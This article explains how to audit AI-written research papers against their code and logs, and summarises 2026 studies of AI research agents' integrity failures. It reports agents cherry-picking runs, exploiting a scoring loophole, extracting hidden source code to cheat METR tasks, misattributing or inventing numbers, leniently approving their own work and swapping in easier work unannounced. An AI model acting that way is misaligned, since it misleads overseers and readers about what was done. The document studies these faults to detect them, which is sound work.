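A biased instruction can change an agent's verdict without changing its estimates much. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In one condition, the instructions told them to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals. Claude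 Code's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. In five of 20 runs, up from one, Codex used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. An auditor who compared only the estimates would miss these changes, so the record should also contain the rule for reaching a verdict and when the agent adopted it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the agents' raw exchanges with the language model and all the code they committed in two machine-learning projects, and found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a good score without properly doing the task. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

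Two projects can't establish how often agents behave this well. Different instructions may also explain part of the contrast with the employment data.

### What each remedy needs from the record

The simplest protection is to hide the test scores until the team has chosen a run by its validation score. In the ten-line log, this would have produced a score of 70.6%. An auditor can confirm that the team did this if the record shows when each program opened the test data and when the team made its final choice. The experiments by Luo and colleagues showed that it is not enough to say in the instructions that the test labels are withheld, because a system may still be able to calculate test scores itself.

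If the team has already looked at the test scores, it can evaluate the chosen model on fresh data. The auditor then needs the saved model, or the exact code and settings, and evidence that the team fixed them before it saw the new data. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply a similar idea to studies that use language models to generate or label data. Researchers can adjust the prompt or output format until they get the result they want, so they propose registering the study in advance for the next language model, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet.

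Without fresh data, the auditor can sometimes use the old test set to estimate how much of the best run's score was luck, if every run's answer to every test item is available. The auditor randomly splits the items in half, picks the run that scores best on one half, records its score on the other, and repeats this many times. The average drop between the two scores measures how much picking the best run inflates its score. The method somewhat overstates the luck in the original result, because scores on half the items vary more. It also can't correct for changes the team made to the model after seeing earlier test scores.

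Another remedy is to report all the runs. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents test the same hypothesis on the same data and found the kind of disagreement seen among human research teams. They call for multiverse-style reporting, which shows the results of many reasonable analyses together. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) presents Agentic Bootstrap, a tool that compares an agent's finding with those the agent produces when the prompt changes slightly.

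For machine-learning papers, a team can report the expected best score for each number of attempts. The seven test scores in the ten-line log average 70.5%, which is the expected score of one run picked at random. The expected best of three runs is 72.0%, and the best of all seven is 73.4%. A reader can see that the expected best score passes 72.0% only with more than three attempts. The calculation needs a complete list of scores, and it treats the runs as interchangeable, although later ones may have benefited from earlier ones. It is better to calculate the expected scores from validation results and keep the test set for one final result.

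The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, puts a program between the team and the held-out data. The team asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training and held-out data. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, and the team learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. The program can return these noisy held-out values only a limited number of times before the statistical guarantee ends.

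A model that has memorised its training examples would use up that allowance quickly, because its training accuracy would nearly always be far above its held-out accuracy. The team could instead compare held-out accuracy with accuracy on a validation set. To check that the method worked as intended, an auditor needs a log of every question and answer, and evidence that nobody could open the held-out data any other way.

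The replay test that Gunsilius and colleagues developed can correct a p-value after the fact. In the employment data with no real effects, it reduced the share of significant results from 98.0% to 5.1%. However, it misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the researchers added an increase in employment of 6.2 percentage points, the test chosen in advance detected it 78.8% of the time, and the replay test found a significant effect 49.5% of the time. The replay test also needs more than a list of final scores, because the auditor has to run the original agent again. In this comparison, that took 240 further runs for each dataset.

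## How is an audit of logs and code carried out?

The tests for all four faults use the same files, so an auditor can work through a study's record once, in a fixed order. Programs can do much of the work, but a person or a language model has to make a decision at every step.

| Step | What a fixed program can do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and freeze the record | Copy the files and fingerprint each one | Which files belong to the study |
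| Check that it is complete | Find missing or unreadable files and gaps in the run numbers | Whether a gap matters |
| List the claims | Extract every number | Which statements are conclusions, and what each one asserts |
| Trace numbers and methods | Find matching values; recalculate averages and metrics | Whether a value belongs to the experiment described; whether the code implements the stated method |
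| Rerun what can be rerun | Run the scripts; compare the results with a set tolerance | Whether a repair to the code changes the method |
| Compare all runs with those reported | List the runs that the paper leaves out | Whether the team had a good reason to leave them out |
| Try to refute each finding | Check that the quoted evidence exists | Whether an innocent explanation fits |
| Decide | Apply scoring rules fixed in advance | How serious the fault is, and what the authors should do |

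### Freezing the record and finding its gaps

The auditor first copies the whole project, including its version history and any agent trace, to read-only storage. The auditor then computes each file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. If someone later disputes a finding, both sides can compare checksums to check whether they have the same files.

Checksums are even more useful if the team stored them with each run, because they then link the result to the code that produced it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes a case in which reviewers recovered the records of two completed runs. The checksums matched the intended programs, so the reviewers could accept a comparison between the results. In another case, the archive contained the right code, but nothing connected it to the reported runs, so the claim remained unverified.

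Next, a program can check that every file the code needs exists and opens, since a file with the right name may still be useless. In one project that *Beyond the Text* examined, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page.

Missing files rule out many audits at this stage. *Beyond the Text* started with 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and could audit only 96. Of the others, 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, ten lacked code and three lacked a report. It classed these 92 as unverifiable, since a missing file is not evidence that a result is false.

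An agent's own notes can help the auditor navigate a large record. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research in which the coding agent recorded its decisions and output files at the end of each session. But the auditor should check such notes against the raw data. The report also describes agents announcing success when the output was plainly broken, such as a prediction error of exactly zero.

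### Listing the claims and what each one needs

A program that extracts every number from a paper will miss conclusions that contain no number and include many numbers that are only settings. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* therefore used a language model to extract the conclusions that each report presented as established, along with their conditions and comparisons. The model merged repeated statements and ignored plans and hypotheses.

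The audit then checked up to three relations for each claim. If the claim relies on earlier research, the cited source must support it. If it credits a result to a method, the program that ran must have used that method. If it draws a conclusion from an experiment, the completed runs must justify the conclusion and how widely it is said to apply.

A language model judged these relations and quoted its evidence. Programs checked that each quotation was in the file and that the evidence didn't merely restate the report. They also recalculated the numbers and required a record of execution for any claim about the method, since code in a folder may never have run. A claim was "supported" if every necessary relation held and "drifted" if at least one failed. It was "unverifiable" if the records were too incomplete to tell.

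The same label can cover both minor and serious mismatches. One report on traffic forecasting gave error reductions of 1.06–1.75% in tests with missing sensors. The recorded values ran from 1.050025% to 1.756577%, so the range should have been 1.05–1.76%. The audit marked the claim as drifted, although the method had won all 12 comparisons. It also marked as drifted a report that stated the opposite of a technique's actual effect on all three of its tasks.

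The researchers audited their own system, XCIENTIST, and three others on the same three research tasks. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the 198 checks whose result was "unverifiable". The table adds up the published counts, in which one claim can account for more than one check.

| System | Checks | Drifted at first | Unverifiable at first | Drifted after the wider search | Unverifiable after the wider search |
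|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

Of the 198 unverifiable checks, 135 turned out to be supported, so an auditor who treated missing evidence as a fault would usually have been wrong. But the wider search also found 35 mismatches, about twice the 17 found at first. When a check is unverifiable, an auditor should therefore search again or ask the authors for the missing files. The comparison between systems is less reliable, because XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit and converted their competitors' records to fit it.

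### Matching a number to the right run

Finding a published number somewhere in the results is a weak test of whether the results support it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that looked only for a matching value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers.

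The researchers wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around each number. For a number in a table, those words are the row label, column heading and caption. The program searches only files that other programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results, because a number in the agent's own notes may not have come from an experiment. When a stored value rounds to the published one, the program measures how many words the stored value's label and location share with the text around the claim.

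The program then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers substituted for the published one in the same sentence or table cell. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the published number only if the overlap in words is large enough and no decoy matches as well.

In one paper, the program certified a reported entropy of 0.8749 bits because it matched a stored value of 0.87487 labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it. Human labellers agreed with both decisions.

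The labellers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. An auditor can therefore run the program first, use a language model to sort the claims it doesn't certify, and have a person check the most important numbers.

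### Searching a log too long to read

A short script can extract simple facts from a log of any length, such as every test score, every run and every opened file, as long as the programs recorded them in a consistent format. It can't easily determine why an agent switched datasets after the third run.

The whole record may be too long even for a language model to read. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 records of failed AI-agent runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They gave a language model read-only tools to open and search the files, and asked it to find the first error that mattered.

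Models asked to find why an agent had failed tended to settle on the first plausible explanation. The researchers let each model answer, then told it over three further turns to challenge its answer and look at evidence it had not yet read. This raised the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction, so the wording matters more for some models than for others. Finding why an agent failed is a different task from finding faults in research, though both require searching a long record.

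More turns don't always help. Raj and colleagues found that on much shorter records, where the model had already read most of the evidence, further questioning often made it replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It helps to keep track of what the auditor has read. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* divides long records into blocks and uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by matching words, to find the blocks most relevant to each claim. The method records the location of every block and any gaps in coverage, and it doesn't treat unread material as proof that an experiment never happened.

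### Reading the code, then running it

ReAgent, the tool in *Beyond the Text*, checks a project in two stages. In the first, static stage, it reads the files without running them. For each claim, it records the method's components, the dataset, the metric, the settings and the reported result. It skims the instructions, configuration files and main scripts, then reads the relevant code closely and links it to the claims. This can expose a method with no code behind it, a component the program never uses, or a result typed in by hand. ReAgent ends this stage by listing the experiments to run and the output to expect from each.

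In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the tests and another runs them. The second agent may correct file paths or the software setup but may not change the method. After each attempt, the first agent decides whether the evidence is enough or another attempt is worthwhile. Each claim ends up labelled Matched, Mismatched, Blocked or Not Reproduced.

The label "blocked" protects authors from an unfair verdict. The project with a web page in place of a trained model reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent obtained 30.66. Without the model, ReAgent could run only the final evaluation, so its lower score did not contradict the reported one.

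To test ReAgent, the researchers had three Claude models suggest possible faults in the 96 auditable projects, and three of the researchers checked every suggestion. They also inspected the projects where the models found nothing. In total, they found faults in the code of 28 projects. The table compares ReAgent with Codex, a general coding agent, and with a version of Luo and colleagues' auditor that only reads files. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

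| Method | Faulty projects flagged, out of 28 | Sound projects flagged, out of 68 | Right about both code and results, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted auditor by Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 | Not tested |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 34 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 68 |

The adapted auditor flagged almost everything, but its designers built it to find flawed methods, not differences between a report and its code. ReAgent did much better, though 16 of its 39 flags were false alarms, so a person still has to check what it flags.

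Auditors need to read the code as well as run it, because faulty code can still reproduce the reported numbers. Of the 33 projects whose reported numbers were reproducible, eight had faulty code, and ReAgent's static stage detected seven of those eight.

A careless rerun can also mislead. One project reported an increase in AUC-ROC from 99.31% to 99.42%. Codex simplified the experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got 99.42%.

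When a rerun would cost too much, the auditor can recalculate the metric from saved answers. The auditor in *RECLAIM* writes its own scoring scripts and never repeats the experiment. Recalculating can expose a scoring error, but not a fault in how the team trained the model.

For a full rerun, the auditor should decide in advance how close the new result has to be to the reported one. *RECLAIM* fixes the target result, the tolerance and the computing budget before an agent starts. Even so, in 76 of 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the difference came from random seeds and hardware.

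### Trying to refute a finding

By this point, the auditor has a list of suspected faults, including any runs missing from the paper. A second checker should try to refute each one before anyone accuses the authors. The checker might find that a missing run had crashed, or that an appendix discloses a change of dataset.

Repeating a check with the same language model and taking a majority vote, as *ScientistOne* does, reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time. A different model or a person is more likely to catch those. When people reviewed 20 selected verdicts for *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, they changed six, all to "supported". In five of the six, they had found records that were missing from the automated auditor's files.

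Fixed rules can make the verdicts more consistent. In *RECLAIM*, the language model records the type and severity of each violation, and a program turns these into a score. A serious violation, such as copying the result from the paper, always gives a score of zero. The score still depends on which violations the model classifies as serious, so a person should make the final decision after hearing from the authors.

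### One table cell from start to finish

Suppose a table in the leaf team's paper gives an accuracy of 78.6% for a model with colour correction, tested on field photographs. According to the caption, this is the mean over five seeds. The best earlier method scored 77.2%.

A program finds three stored values that round to 78.6%. One comes from the white-paper photographs and another is a validation score. The third, 0.7862, is in the right results file under the label `field_test_mean`. The program recalculates it from the saved answers of the five runs and gets the same value. The auditor reads the code and finds that it applies colour correction, and confirms from the log that the test used all 1,000 field photographs.

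The auditor can afford three reruns with new seeds. The five published scores have a standard deviation of 0.59 points. If only chance separates the new runs from the old ones, the two means should differ in 95% of cases by no more than

2.78 × 0.59 × √(1/5 + 1/3) ≈ 1.2 points

The multiplier is 2.78, larger than the usual 1.96, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The tolerance covers only randomness in training, since the auditor uses the same test photographs. The reruns score 77.0%, 78.1% and 76.2%. Their mean is 77.1%, which is 1.5 points below the published value and outside the tolerance.

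The auditor then lists every run with these settings:

| Run | Test accuracy | In the published mean? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 76.2% | No |
| 3 | 78.4% | Yes |
| 4 | 75.8% | No |
| 5 | 78.8% | Yes |
| 6 | 76.9% | No |
| 7 | 78.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 77.3% | No |
| 9 | 79.5% | Yes |

The team published the mean of the five highest scores. A second checker looks for reasons to leave out the other four runs. The team was right to exclude run 4, because a full disk had cut off its training data, but the record contains no reason for excluding runs 2, 6 and 8.

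The eight valid runs have a mean of 77.9% and a standard deviation of 1.08 points. That is nearly double the standard deviation of the published five, because dropping the low scores also hid much of the variation. With all eight runs, the tolerance becomes 1.7 points, and the reruns fall within it.

The person who decides the case concludes that the team calculated 78.6% correctly but from selected runs. The paper should report 77.9% and the number of runs. The lead over the earlier method falls from 1.4 points to 0.7. Even if the earlier score is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the new lead runs from −0.2 to 1.6, so the team can no longer claim a clear improvement. The record doesn't show whether anyone left out the three runs on purpose.

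### What to do with the affected runs

The auditor could correct that table cell because the missing runs were sound. If test data has leaked into a run, the run's score is unusable. The best remedy is to fix the leak and repeat the run. When that is impossible, the auditor has to choose between dropping the affected runs, counting them as failures and keeping them.

Dropping faulty runs does little harm if the faults are random, such as those caused by a full disk. It distorts the result if the faults cluster in the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier. Counting faulty runs as failures gives a system no reward for cheating, but it underestimates a system that could have succeeded honestly. Keeping the original scores makes sense only if the faults could not have affected them.

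The choice can matter more than anything else in the analysis. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

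| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Dropping the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. An auditor should likewise publish the alternatives when they differ this much, and should choose the main rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, the auditor could pick the rule that gives the preferred answer, which would also be post-hoc selection.

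## What have audits of AI-written papers found?

In 2026, four studies checked AI-written papers against the files behind them. Two of them reported overall failure rates, 28% of papers in one and 84% in the other. Most of the problems were mismatches between a paper and the work behind it, such as a method that is missing from the code or a number that contradicts the logs. The auditors reported benchmark selection bias, data leakage, metric misuse and post-hoc selection much less often, partly because they had few ways to find them.

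### What volunteers found in 140 papers

The files behind the 166 papers by FARS are public, so Tang and colleagues could ask volunteers to check the papers against them. They chose 88 of the 583 applicants to an open call, and all 88 had experience of peer review. In March and April 2026, 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers. Reviewers picked papers in their own fields and had to compare the claims with the code, logs and raw outputs.

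The reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Tang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the written comments by type of problem. The last column of the table counts the reviews that mentioned that row's problem and also recorded a violation, though the violation may have concerned a different problem. One review can appear in several rows.

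| Type of problem | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that record a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Invented references | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
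| False novelty or contamination | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

Faulty design includes making unfair comparisons and omitting unfavourable runs from the paper. Reviewers often treated these problems as ordinary weaknesses, but nearly all who mentioned an invented method also recorded a violation. In all, 124 reviews (44.0%) described at least one of the problems in the table.

Reviewers of the same paper seldom agreed about violations. Of the 140 papers, 45 had one review, 48 had two and 47 had three. If the 47 reported violations had been spread at random across the reviews, about 42 papers would have been flagged. If reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, about 23 would have been. The actual number was 39, much closer to the random figure. Some reviewers may have missed problems that others found, or they may have disagreed about what counts as a violation. The share of flagged papers therefore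 depends on how many reviews each paper had, and would probably have been higher if every paper had had three.

Violations were also most common in the papers that reviewers liked least. Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating, but in 2.0% of those with the highest rating anyone gave. A reviewer who finds a fabricated result will give a low rating because of it, so this difference doesn't show that bad papers are more likely to be dishonest.

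The reviewers were not fully independent of the developers. Two of the named reviewers work at Analemma, the company that built FARS, and co-wrote the report. Reviewers disclosed using a language model in about three-quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text.

### Papers whose scores or methods did not match the code

*ScientistOne* (May 2026) presents an AI scientist system of the same name and the Chain-of-Evidence Integrity Audit. The researchers, from Google Cloud, applied the audit to 75 papers by five systems, including their own. Each system attempted five computing problems three times each, such as reducing the cost of sending data through cloud networks. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between the systems came mostly from how their developers had organised the work.

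The audit has four checks. The score check reruns the code and allows the score to differ by 1%, or more if it varies a lot between runs. The rules check looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by storing the answers to known test cases. The reference check searches scholarly databases for every work in the bibliography. The method check compares the code with the paper. Language models vote on the rules and method checks. People verified every problem found by the score, rules and reference checks, and a sample of the verdicts from the method check.

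| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke the rules | References that do not exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

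The score check covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one task depends on the speed of the computer.

One paper by AutoResearchClaw describes a method for scheduling database transactions that uses a compact encoding, a fast cost estimate and careful spacing of the busiest transactions, but the code does none of this. The paper's reported score of 3,311 is still within about 3% of the 3,214 that the code averaged when the researchers reran it.

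A failed score check does not always mean that the published number was wrong. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed helper files that were missing from the rerun. Other checks failed because of random variation or because the scoring program differed from the official one.

The AI Scientist v2 failed the score check seven times. In four of these cases, the language model that wrote the paper was given summaries of many experiments and took the score from a different experiment than the one that produced the final solution. One paper reports 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. The researchers call this cherry-picking, but another of the four papers reports a score 4.7% lower than its solution's actual score, on a task where higher is better. That looks more like a mix-up than an attempt to inflate the result.

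The researchers designed the audit, built one of the systems and adapted the other four to the tasks, which gave their own system an advantage. Its writing process compares each claim in a draft with the recorded evidence, much as the audit does. The AI Scientist v2 was at a particular disadvantage because its developers built it to train machine-learning models, not to solve problems of this kind. Its instructions to test several settings led it to import the scoring program and use it to tune its solutions, which accounts for most of its rule violations. The researchers therefore advise leaving it out of comparisons on the rules and method checks.

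ScientistOne's perfect result on the rules check is also doubtful. On one task, three systems independently found the same loophole, which let them rearrange a table's columns without the scoring program detecting the change. Five language-model judges voted on each solution. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so neither counted as a violation. An appendix discloses this. The researchers did not estimate how many other problems the audit missed.

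### One failed item fails the paper

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, report the highest failure rate of the four studies. They asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 research problems, each an unpublished follow-up to one of the scientists' own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers with their code and logs.

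The agents' instructions listed the required experiments and files, along with rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. For each problem, Lee and colleagues turned the rules into a list of yes-or-no integrity items. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a submission had to pass an item in at least three of the four gradings to be counted as passing it.

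Under the main rule, a submission had to pass every integrity item, and 114 of the 135 failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalysed the published gradings, counted 2,376 items, or about 18 per submission. Even a careful agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 18 independent items would pass all of them only about 40% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried a looser rule that requires a submission to pass 90% of its items. Each submission has about 18 items, so the rule usually allows one failure.

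| Agent | Share of integrity items passed | Papers passing every item, out of 15 | Papers passing at least 90%, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Each of the other six agents | 54.4% to 66.5% | 0 | 0 |

The looser rule more than doubles the number of passes for Claude Opus 5.5, which usually makes few mistakes. It makes no difference for the six weakest agents, which failed about six to eight items per paper on average. Even under the looser rule, 104 of the 135 submissions (77%) fail.

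Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven kinds, and one submission can count towards several:

| Kind of failure | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
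| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Many of the failures behind these counts look small individually. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples from the judge's explanations. One paper reports 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another reports ten random seeds where the agent ran nine. Both papers fail under the strict rule because they misreport the experiment.

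### Agents that approved their own work

The agents had plenty of opportunity to correct such mistakes. They had no time limit, and whenever an agent stopped, the researchers' software restarted it and prompted it to assess its own submission. This continued until the agent judged the work complete or reached five rounds.

To see why this helped so little, Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

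Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the first, it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An auditor should compare the completed runs with the original plan, not with a list the agent made later.

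An agent can also report its failures openly. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged in its trace that its method had missed a target and done worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, and it then wrote a paper based on those results. The paper didn't mislead readers, because it admitted that the scientist's goal hadn't been met.

Some of the differences between agents may come from the software that ran them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the program for checking whether a submission was complete much more often failed to run for some Claude-based agents than for others.

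### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own 15, and gave itself the best result. A language model may favour text that resembles its own, so there is reason to doubt this result.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts, but the comparison barely covered integrity. The scientists read anonymised papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and commented on whether each met its goal, what its main weaknesses were, and how it compared with their original work. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments about meeting the goal, and with about 80% of their comments on weaknesses that the grading items covered. None of the papers was by GPT-6 Astra, and none of the three questions involved checking a paper against its logs.

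The judge was fairly consistent. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the verdict changed between gradings for 11 of the full 135 submissions, a small share of the total but a large number next to the 21 that passed.

GPT-6 Astra does not appear to have favoured OpenAI's agents when judging them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, grade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and integrity items. Claude Opus 5.5 was less harsh on OpenAI's agents, failing them on 1.3% of items, compared with 3.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents did best under both judges.

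Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient, passing 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 was also a contestant, and it was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. However, with so few submissions, chance could easily explain the differences between companies (p = 0.26).

The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote to trace numbers to their sources, which doesn't use a language model, also gives OpenAI's agents the highest scores. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers, because the program could not process the rest. Together with the second judge's results, this is good evidence that OpenAI's agents kept their papers closer to the record, but it doesn't confirm exactly how many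 papers should have passed.

The same program casts doubt on the good result for Claude Opus 5.5. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had only two or three items per submission about whether numbers were traceable, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since the program also misses many numbers that a person can trace.

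### Were the unsupported numbers invented?

A number can contradict the record because the agent made it up or because it misattributed a real result, copying it from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. They base this on 211 numbers, not counting settings and extraction errors. Of these, 158 were traceable, 47 appeared in the agent's files only in connection with something else, and six did not appear at all. Misattributed numbers therefore made up 47 of the 53 unsupported ones, or 89%, which the researchers adjusted to 81% to allow for how they had chosen the sample.

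Some of the examples are real results with the wrong label. One paper reports the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Others report a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several.

However, the counts are weaker evidence against invention than they seem. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented number may match one of them by coincidence. About 88% of the researchers' decoys, which were slightly altered numbers, matched something in the files. So even if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, most could have matched an unrelated entry and been labeled "wrong source".

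At least one example looks like such a coincidence. A paper claims that a method multiplies the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match the researchers give is a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. They say that matches with unrelated lines occurred in only a few cases, but they don't publish a count for each pattern. Misattribution is clearly common, but the true share could be well below 81%.

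Some of the six numbers without a match came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so the missing matches don't prove that the agent made the numbers up either.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Auditor | What counted as a failure | Who wrote the papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | One to three volunteers per paper | A reviewer recorded a violation | FARS | 39 of 140 papers (28%) |
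| *ScientistOne* | Reruns, database searches and language models, with some human checks | A mismatch between method and code | Five systems using one language model | 36 of 75 papers (48%) |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, four times per paper | Failing any of about 18 items | Nine agents | 114 of 135 papers (84%) |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Two of the researchers | A number without the right source | Agents from the study by Lee and colleagues | 53 of 211 numbers (25%) |

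The *ScientistOne* figure is a minimum for the share of papers with any problem, because some papers that passed the method check may have failed another check. The last row counts numbers instead of papers. The researchers deliberately included many numbers that their program had already certified, so the share of unsupported numbers in a typical paper is probably higher.

Much of the gap between 28% and 84% comes from what the auditors counted. In 44.0% of reviews, the reviewer described one of the eight problems, whether or not they recorded a violation. If Tang and colleagues had counted every paper with such a review, the share of papers would have been between about 44%, if reviewers of the same paper always agreed, and about 65%, if their comments were independent.

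A more lenient judge would also have lowered Lee and colleagues' failure rate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 submissions in its sample that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one of the six that GPT-6 Astra had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 would fail about 62% of them. These are rough calculations from small or unrepresentative samples, but they bring the two studies' failure rates much closer together.

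The agents in *Into the Unknown* also had more requirements to break. Each followed a scientist's detailed specification, and a paper could fail because the agent had silently changed one part of the procedure. FARS chose its own questions and wrote its own plans, so its reviewers had no outside specification to compare with the work. The reviewers also had less time for each paper than a program that can search every file four times.

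Results also depend on the agent. In the study by Lee and colleagues, failure rates ranged from 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 100% for six other agents, on the same problems and under the same rule. The language model isn't the only reason for such differences. *ScientistOne* compared systems that all used the same model, and the share of papers whose method did not match the code still ranged from 7% to 80%. AutoResearchClaw, which had the highest share, writes its papers in a separate phase without access to the logic of the final program.

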